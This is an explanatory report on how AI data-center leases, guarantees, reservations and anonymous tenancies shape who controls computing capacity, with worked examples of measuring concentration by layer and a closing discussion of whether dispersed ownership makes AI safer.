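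Google's takeover rights don't matter while Anthropic pays its rent. Anthropic has two five-year extension options. If it uses both, the total rent would come to about $33 billion, and it could stay in the last of the buildings until 2058. Google's role may end long before then. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google's backstop lasts until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating. If Google's takeover rights expire with the backstop, Google would lose its claim on the buildings once Anthropic's credit is strong enough not to need Google's support.

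### Four ways to claim future space

A tenant that expects to grow can also negotiate rights to the landlord's next building. An option, like those CoreWeave used at Core Scientific's sites, lets its holder lease more space on terms the parties have already agreed. A right of first refusal is weaker because it applies only when the landlord has an offer from someone else, which the holder can then match.

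Suppose a landlord has 100 MW to lease and an AI company offers $2.4 million per megawatt a year. If an existing tenant has an option at $1.8 million, it can take the space at that price. If the tenant has only a right of first refusal, it has to match the $2.4 million or let the AI company lease the space. A right of first refusal may also deter bids, because a bidder could spend months negotiating a lease that the tenant then takes.

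| Right | What the holder can do | What it costs the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Lease the space on agreed terms | A higher rent from someone else |
| Reservation | Have space held for it, on terms the parties may still have to settle | Time, if the holder never leases it |
| First refusal | Match another company's offer | Bidders that don't want to be outmatched |
| Exclusivity period | Negotiate without competition for a short time | A few weeks' delay |

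The names of these rights can be misleading, so the contract's terms matter more. When Fluidstack leased its first two buildings at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf gave it 30 days of exclusivity on the third. Fluidstack leased that building within days, and Cooley described the deal as the exercise of an expansion option.

Landlords can hold claims on future projects too. In October 2025 TeraWulf secured the exclusive right to own up to 51% of Fluidstack's next data center project of about 168 MW, on terms similar to those at Abernathy, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025). TeraWulf has since agreed to sell its share of Abernathy to a group led by Fluidstack for about $530 million. TeraWulf did not say in its announcement of the sale whether it had kept its claim on the next project.

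### AMD's reservation at Core Scientific

AMD claimed much more capacity in July 2026, when it leased 377 MW from Core Scientific at three sites in Pecos and Hunt County, Texas, and Muskogee, Oklahoma. A GPU cloud that Core Scientific did not name leased another 152 MW at Auburn, Alabama, and Dalton, Georgia, with AMD supporting its credit. All the leases run for 15 years and have three five-year extension options, so they could last until the 2050s.

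Core Scientific reported that AMD also reserved the right to lease another 1,925 MW through December 28, 2028. With the first leases, the total is about 2,450 MW, which the companies round to 2.5 gigawatts. The reserved capacity alone is more than twice the roughly 920 MW that Core Scientific could lease to customers at the end of 2025, so most of it must be for buildings and power supplies that don't exist yet. Core Scientific thinks Pecos and Muskogee could each support up to 1,000 MW of leasable capacity, using both grid power and electricity generated on site.

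Core Scientific has not published the details that determine how much AMD's reservation restricts it. AMD can use the reservation only "at certain times and under certain circumstances". Core Scientific might have to keep the space empty until AMD decides, or it might only have to offer AMD each new hall before anyone else. Having to keep the space empty would be a serious obstacle for another tenant, such as CoreWeave, if it wanted to expand at Pecos before 2029, while having to offer AMD each hall first would only slow that tenant down.

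AMD's warrants give it a reason to use the reservation. They let AMD buy up to 30 million Core Scientific shares for $23.47 each, the average market price over the five trading days before the deal. AMD earns the right to buy 12,222 shares for each megawatt leased under the agreements, and it earned the right to about 6.5 million on signing. At that rate, AMD would have to lease about the full 2,450 MW to earn all 30 million.

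Google can buy its TeraWulf shares for almost nothing, so its right to buy them is valuable at nearly any share price. AMD's warrants pay off only if Core Scientific's shares rise above $23.47, so AMD gains most if it fills the sites and Core Scientific also prospers.

Core Scientific also benefits from the deal. The first 529 MW could bring in more than $14 billion of base revenue over 15 years, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Lands $14 Billion AMD AI Data Center Deal*. That is about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, compared with $1.44 million from CoreWeave, although the leases may divide costs differently. But if AMD lets the reservation lapse at the end of 2028, Core Scientific could have turned away other companies for more than two years and gained nothing.

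### Whether AMD can choose the chips and customers

AMD designs chips and has no obvious need for hundreds of megawatts of its own. In their joint announcement, AMD and Core Scientific said that the space was for AMD's customers to run its Instinct AI chips, along with its processors and software. AMD can now offer customers a powered hall for the chips they buy. This could help it win customers that would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in this market.

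AMD can probably decide who uses the space at the three sites where it is the tenant. A tenant normally chooses its subtenants and licensees, although the landlord often has to consent. AMD has no reason to let a customer fill its space with Nvidia chips. It will also work with Core Scientific on the design of the buildings, so they may suit AMD's racks better than anyone else's.

AMD's position at Auburn and Dalton is weaker because the GPU cloud is the tenant there. The agreements protect AMD's equipment in the halls and let AMD cure certain defaults by the cloud, but don't require it to. AMD also has unspecified rights and obligations under the agreements after certain serious defaults. Core Scientific's filing describes no AMD veto over the cloud's chips or customers.

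AMD could have secured such a veto in a private contract with the cloud company, perhaps a chip supply agreement. It also had leverage before the leases were signed, because the cloud company presumably needed AMD's support to get them. A chipmaker that backs a young company's rent for 15 years can reasonably expect that company to buy its chips.

The reservation may influence the choice of chips more than either set of leases does. Core Scientific's competitors and its own CoreWeave halls can still house Nvidia systems. But until the end of 2028, a company that wants to put Nvidia chips in a new Core Scientific building may have to wait for AMD to decline the space.

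### AMD and Anthropic at Rockdale

AMD has a similar but smaller arrangement with Riot at Rockdale, Texas. According to Rallies' *AMD Secures 10-Year, $311 Million Riot Data Center Lease*, it leased 25 MW there for ten years, with delivery between January and May 2026. AMD can extend the lease three times, by five years each time, and expand to 200 MW. It pays about $1.2 million per megawatt a year, half of what Riot's newer tenant, reportedly Anthropic, has agreed to pay for 191 MW at the same site.

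If AMD has an option on the other 175 MW at its original rent, it could save about $200 million a year compared with the newer rate, but if it has only a right of first refusal, it would have to match whatever another tenant offered to get the space. Rallies describes all of the expansion as options but doesn't give the price or the deadline.

AMD's early claim didn't stop Riot from signing Anthropic, a much larger tenant, at Rockdale seven months after AMD's first halls were due. If AMD's rights covered the space that Anthropic leased, AMD must have declined it or agreed to give it up. Otherwise, Riot had enough power at the site for both companies.

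### How much power a guarantor has

Brinsa argues that backstops look like insurance until AI revenue disappoints, and then like ownership. This fairly describes the Lake Mariner agreement, which could make Google either the tenant or a part-owner of the landlord, but only after a default. While Fluidstack keeps to its lease, the agreement doesn't let Google remove it, choose its customers or switch off its machines.

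The usual reply is that a guarantee mainly makes borrowing cheaper. TeraWulf had to raise billions of dollars to build for a young GPU cloud, and lenders worried that the cloud might not be able to pay rent for ten years. Google's backing helped reassure them. In October 2025, investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for $3.2 billion of TeraWulf's bonds, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025).

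The terms of the backstop also suggest that it was designed with lenders in mind. Any termination fee goes into an account named in an agreement with TeraWulf's lenders. Google had to pledge its warrants for the lenders' benefit until the guarantee took effect. The rule requiring Google to take over a well-equipped building protects Akela and its lenders, since a company that only wanted the capacity wouldn't need to be forced to take it.

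Even with Google's guarantee, TeraWulf's bonds were rated just below investment grade and still paid 7.75% interest, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Completes Senior Secured Notes Offering*. That comes to $248 million a year. Each percentage point that the guarantee took off the rate would have saved TeraWulf $32 million a year. On the $5 billion of bonds it plans to sell for the Kentucky campus, each point would save $50 million a year.

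The warrants give a rough idea of what the guarantee was worth to TeraWulf. TeraWulf gave Google shares now worth $480 million for backing $1.8 billion of obligations. To recover that over the five years until the bonds fall due, it would need to save more than five percentage points of interest a year on the $1.8 billion. That is a very large saving, so the guarantee probably did more than lower the rate, and TeraWulf might not have been able to borrow enough without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the shares' value has changed since 2025 and the guarantee may itself have raised their price.

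If a project can't go ahead without a guarantor, the guarantor has bargaining power before signing. TeraWulf announced its Kentucky lease with Anthropic in July 2026 and was seeking about $3.5 billion of debt within days, according to Oladimeji, but Google didn't sign until November. Google could have used those four months to press for terms that favored its own chips. The term Brinsa describes would fit, but Anthropic was already planning to use Google's TPUs, so Google may not have needed to press for it.

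Google also stays involved after signing, with modest powers it can use without waiting for a default. TeraWulf said in its update *Development timeline on track at WULF Compute* that it was coordinating with Fluidstack and Google to have the buildings ready in time for the technology going into them. Akela also needs Google's consent to transfer the recognition agreement to another company, which Google can't unreasonably refuse.

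The value of the takeover right depends on why the tenant fails. Fluidstack pays about $1.9 million per megawatt a year at Lake Mariner, compared with about $2.4 million in Anthropic's newer leases. If Fluidstack failed because of its own debts while demand for AI computing was strong, Google could take over more than 360 MW at the old rent, saving almost $200 million a year compared with the newer rate, assuming the leases cover similar costs.

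If Fluidstack failed because demand had collapsed, Google might have to take the same halls at about $670 million a year. Google would have a right to end the leases early, but TeraWulf has not published the terms.

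## Measuring concentration when each layer has a different owner

A list of landlords can make AI computing look widely spread even when one company uses much of it. Anthropic is the tenant or reported user at TeraWulf's Justified campus, Riot's Rockdale, and Hut 8's River Bend and Beacon Point campuses. Together these could give it almost 1,200 MW if it uses all of River Bend, based partly on figures in The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8*. But only TeraWulf names Anthropic as its tenant, for 401 MW, so a count based on the landlords' announcements would miss two-thirds of that total.

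### What ownership records show

County property records identify the landowner, and sometimes the tenant if the parties have recorded a memorandum of the lease. A company can keep its name out of these records by using a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal the parent. Trade directories can also omit the tenant. Baxtel's *Hut 8*, a directory entry for Beacon Point, gives the street address, the lot size (525 acres) and the utility (AEP Texas), but not the tenant's name. Utility records can show how much power a site may draw, but if the landlord is the utility's customer, they need not name the tenant.

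Listed companies have to tell investors much more, including the length and value of important leases. But US accounting rules let a company report that one customer supplies more than 10% of its revenue without naming the customer. Private companies like Fluidstack don't have to publish such reports. If a listed landlord rents to a private GPU cloud that serves a private AI developer, the filings may identify only the landlord.

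A filed contract is better evidence than a press release of who could take over a site, because press releases rarely discuss defaults. But companies can black out terms in filed contracts that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential. The published form of Google's agreement at Lake Mariner, for example, omits the power threshold for a compulsory takeover.

Researchers can use satellite images to study a data center without its owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through news and satellite images, study permits and company disclosures, and then estimate each site's computing capacity and cost. According to TechSpot, they also use land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment. They estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 MW and has cost $18 billion to build.

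Cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power the chips use, but not of who owns them. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Two rival GPU clouds on a campus with a single operator could therefore count as one data center. Epoch AI's data set has separate entries for owners and known users, according to *AI data centers*, the documentation from GDELT Cloud, which redistributes the data. The users' names still have to come from companies or journalists.

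The data set also covered only an estimated 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025, according to an Epoch AI statement quoted on the social network Poliverso. Epoch AI started with the largest sites, which probably belong disproportionately to the largest companies, so market shares calculated from its data could overstate concentration. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a rival model to private clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Investors may know more about these sites than the public does.

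### The tenant at Beacon Point

In May 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced that a "high-investment-grade tenant" had leased 352 MW of critical IT load for 15 years at Beacon Point, near Corpus Christi, Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the tenant. In July, Hut 8 (2026) announced that the same tenant had leased another 352 MW, which filled the campus. Hut 8's web page *Beacon Point* describes a site planned for several tenants.

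Hut 8 revealed some clues about its tenant. It borrowed $4.25 billion for the first phase, and lenders wanted to know that the tenant could pay. Converge Digest's *Hut 8 Secures $4.25B Investment-Grade Financing for 352 MW Campus* reported that the tenant had a credit rating of AA- or higher, which only a few technology companies have. Hut 8 was also building to a reference design from Nvidia.

In late July the Financial Times identified the tenant as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal. Nvidia had not confirmed this, and Hut 8 did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*. Reuters said in *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

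Even after outsiders learned that Nvidia was the tenant, they didn't know who would use the computers. Nvidia planned to sublet the space to GPU clouds, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 мільярдів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the GPU cloud Lambda would install Nvidia chips there and sell the computing to Anthropic for $35 billion over six years. A source confirmed the deal, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). None of the companies had commented publicly by early September, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026).

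Press accounts of the deal differ on who holds the lease. The Journal reported that Nvidia does, but The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) reported that Lambda does and that Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8. The credit rating supports the Journal's version, because a young GPU cloud is very unlikely to be rated AA-. If Nvidia is the tenant, it can probably choose another cloud when Lambda's rights expire, but it might not have that choice if Lambda is the tenant.

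Reports also conflict on the size of Anthropic's share. Most put it at about 350 MW, but 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, put it at 700 MW. The price suggests that the lower figure is right. At 350 MW, Anthropic would pay about $16.7 million per megawatt a year, close to the $16.3 million in its August deal with Nscale, another GPU cloud (a reported $45 billion over six years for 460 MW). At 700 MW, it would pay Lambda half as much per megawatt. The Korean figure may be the size of Nvidia's whole lease.

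### CleanSpark's lease at Sandersville

In July 2026 the bitcoin miner CleanSpark leased out 175 MW at Sandersville, Georgia, for 20 years. CleanSpark (2026) described the tenant only as a "high-investment grade global technology company". The lease is worth $6.6 billion, or about $1.9 million per megawatt a year, almost the same rate as at Beacon Point. An outsider couldn't have told from the two landlords' July announcements whether the same company had leased both sites.

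The unnamed tenant also obtained exclusivity over CleanSpark's entire 885 MW Texas portfolio, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). It could therefore, for a time, keep competitors from leasing five times as much capacity as it had leased itself. By late November the exclusivity had expired after regulatory conditions changed, and CleanSpark was negotiating with several possible tenants, including the one at Sandersville, according to CFi.CN's *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026).

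When a data center's owner borrows money, investors get another chance to ask who the tenant is. In September, CleanSpark (2026) proposed to sell $2.227 billion of secured notes. Buyers of notes that depend on 20 years of rent have a strong reason to find out who will pay it, but they may have to promise to keep the name private.

Smaller leases can be just as hard to trace. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* that an unnamed AI cloud provider had leased 60 MW in Hunt County, Texas, for ten years. An investigator who learned the provider's name would still have to identify its customers.

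### Why tenants want secrecy

The Next Web inferred that the lease barred Hut 8 from naming its tenant, since Hut 8 had a strong commercial reason to advertise it. Large tenants often ask for confidentiality. A competitor that knew the location and opening date of a new campus could estimate when its rival would have more computing capacity. Landowners and contractors might raise their prices for a rich buyer, and a well-known AI company may worry about attacks on the building.

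Nvidia might have another reason. It sells chips to many GPU clouds, and those that didn't get space at Beacon Point might ask why Lambda did.

Secrecy can also delay local opposition by leaving residents less time to organize. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for a $20 billion campus in Effingham County, Georgia, surprised residents because non-disclosure agreements had kept the negotiations private.

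Most of these purposes need only temporary secrecy. Once the tenant has signed a lease and the landlord has its power contract and permits, the tenant's name has much less effect on land prices or the chance of local approval. A tenant that insists on anonymity for years is more likely to be worried about competitors or security.

### A concentration index for each layer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with a single company scores 10,000, and one with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

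Imagine a market with 1,000 MW of AI computing. Five landlords each own 200 MW. Three AI companies, the end users, lease the halls and hire two GPU clouds to install and run the chips. The index is different for each layer:

| Layer | Shares | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 20% each | 5 × 20² | 2,000 |
| GPU clouds | 70% and 30% | 70² + 30² | 5,800 |
| End users | 60%, 30% and 10% | 60² + 30² + 10² | 4,600 |
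| End users after a takeover | 90% and 10% | 90² + 10² | 8,200 |

The last row shows the scores if the second end user has guaranteed the first one's leases and takes them over after a default. Combining two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 60 × 30, or 3,600 points. The landlords and GPU clouds stay the same, so their scores don't change.

Before the default, the end users' score is 4,600 whether or not the guarantee exists. An analyst who knows about takeover rights should therefore calculate the index twice, once with current shares and once as if companies had used all of those rights. The second figure is a worst case because the defaults may never happen.

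Missing names can also distort the index. If two unnamed tenants with 20% each are really the same company, counting them separately makes the score 800 points too low. The index also treats companies as independent even if one owns part of another. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic, and Nvidia owns part of Lambda.

Averaging the layers' scores would be a mistake, because a landlord's power to withhold capacity differs from a GPU cloud's power to redirect it. If all five landlords bought electricity from one utility, the utility layer would score 10,000, but the utility couldn't choose which AI company used the chips.

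Measured concentration also depends on which capacity counts as part of the market. Suppose the largest technology companies use another 1,000 MW in buildings they own. Including it would halve each landlord's share to 10%, but could make the end users' layer either more or less concentrated, depending on who those companies are.

### Counting the same megawatts more than once

Several companies can announce the same data hall. At one phase of Beacon Point, Hut 8 has leased out 352 MW, Nvidia has reportedly rented it, Lambda will reportedly fill it with chips, and Anthropic will reportedly use about 350 MW of computing there. Counting that capacity once for each company gives about 1,400 MW, four times the real capacity.

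Using different measures makes the problem worse. Beacon Point's first phase needs about 500 MW of utility capacity to supply 352 MW of critical IT load. On December 1, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year lease with another unnamed tenant, a developer of frontier AI models. That project will use about 200 MW of utility capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). At Beacon Point's ratio, 200 MW would supply only about 140 MW of critical IT load, so adding the full 200 MW to the 949 MW of critical IT load that Hut 8 had already leased would overstate the total.

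A landlord's successive announcements can overlap as well. Hut 8's May lease was worth $9.8 billion, and the $19.6 billion it announced in July covers both phases, so adding the two amounts counts the first lease twice. The often-quoted $50 billion figure assumes that the tenant will use every renewal option and stay for 30 years.

The Energy Mag warned against adding the $35 billion Anthropic will pay Lambda to Hut 8's $19.6 billion, because the two sums pay for different things under different contracts. The first six years of rent on one phase, rising 3% a year, should come to about $3.4 billion, or roughly a tenth of Anthropic's payments to Lambda. Some of Anthropic's money will presumably reach Hut 8 through Lambda and Nvidia. The amount Lambda pays Nvidia is private, so outsiders can't tell how much Nvidia keeps.

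Contract lengths help show who could control the hall over time. Anthropic's agreement lasts six years and Nvidia's leases last 15, so Nvidia or Lambda could have about nine years to offer the hall to someone else after Anthropic's agreement ends. A list of only current end users would not include this later control.

To avoid double counting, an analyst can list each hall once, with its critical IT load and separate columns for its landlord, tenant, chip owner and end user. The total load for each layer should then match, except where halls are empty or names are missing.

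### Signs that fewer companies are gaining control

The table lists some developments that could concentrate control, along with less worrying explanations for each.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| One company can take over leases at many sites | It lends its credit so that its chip customers can get buildings | Whether the rights end when the tenant's credit improves, and what the company does with the first hall it takes over |
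| A landlord merges with a chip owner | The merged company saves money and avoids disputes over repairs | Whether rival GPU clouds can still rent and renew on similar terms |
| A chipmaker leases data halls | Young GPU clouds can't get large leases alone | Whether subtenants may install another company's chips |
| A tenant reserves much more space than it leases | New power supplies take years to arrive | What the tenant pays for the claim, and whether it gives up space it doesn't need |
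| One end user has contracts with many suppliers | It wants protection if one of them fails | Its share of all capacity, and how much of that it leaves idle |

Google now backs $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, according to The Next Web. That would cover roughly 5,000 to 5,700 MW at the $7.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt that Google guaranteed for Fluidstack at TeraWulf's sites. The total doesn't show how many of the guarantees include takeover rights. The guarantees at TeraWulf's sites help Google sell its own chips, so it may have made them for that reason rather than to gain control of capacity. But the same contracts could give Google many halls at once if several tenants failed in a downturn.

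The evidence about landlords merging with chip owners is mixed. CoreWeave failed to buy Core Scientific, but IREN already owns both its buildings and its chips. If other landlords do the same, a GPU cloud that rents its data centers could end up competing with its landlord.

Nvidia is harder to place because it appears in several layers. At Beacon Point it supplied the reference design, will supply the chips and reportedly holds the lease, and it has also invested in Lambda. An index calculated separately for each layer would miss this combination. In late August Nvidia paused a revenue-sharing program because of internal antitrust concerns, according to The Next Web. The pause suggests that some people at Nvidia saw a competition risk in at least one of its dealings with GPU clouds. It doesn't show that the Beacon Point lease is anticompetitive. The terms of Lambda's sublease would be much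 better evidence on that question.

Claims on future space often get less attention than leases. In a note to its May announcement, Hut 8 disclosed that Fluidstack has a right of first offer on 1,000 MW of possible expansion at River Bend, four times what Fluidstack has leased there. Such a right normally requires the landlord to offer the space to the holder first. AMD's reservation at Core Scientific is larger. CleanSpark's tenant let its exclusivity expire within about four months. That fits the innocent explanation better than an attempt to keep competitors out, although the change in regulation may have made the Texas sites less attractive.

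### Does dispersed ownership make AI safer?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace much of that help. Like many researchers who study AI and concentrated power, they recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. On this argument, the end users' layer matters most, because a company must use the computers, not just own the building, to gain such an advantage.

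Having many landlords is a weaker safeguard. In the 1,000 MW example, each landlord could cut off at most 200 MW, so the largest end user, with 600 MW, would keep at least 400 MW if one landlord refused to serve it. Several landlords would have to act together to stop it, probably in breach of their leases and without knowing what its computers were doing.

Concentration can also help regulators, who can inspect two GPU clouds more easily than fifty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can regulate AI through its hardware partly because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. But it also warns that such controls could concentrate power, since whoever runs them could decide who gets to develop AI.

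Another objection is that more independent developers mean more chances for one of them to misuse AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would misuse it would be about 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. But a developer with a tenth of the computing power may be able to do less damage than one with a third, and the other nine could help defend against it.

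Buying from many suppliers may also spread risk less than it seems to. The Next Web pointed out that most of Anthropic's new suppliers use Nvidia chips, in buildings Nvidia helped to secure. That criticism is fair for the deals with GPU clouds, but counting suppliers rather than their capacity exaggerates Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia. According to the same article, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers five gigawatts and includes access to Amazon's Trainium chips. That is about six times the combined capacity of the Lambda and Nscale deals, and Anthropic also plans to use several gigawatts of Google's TPUs.
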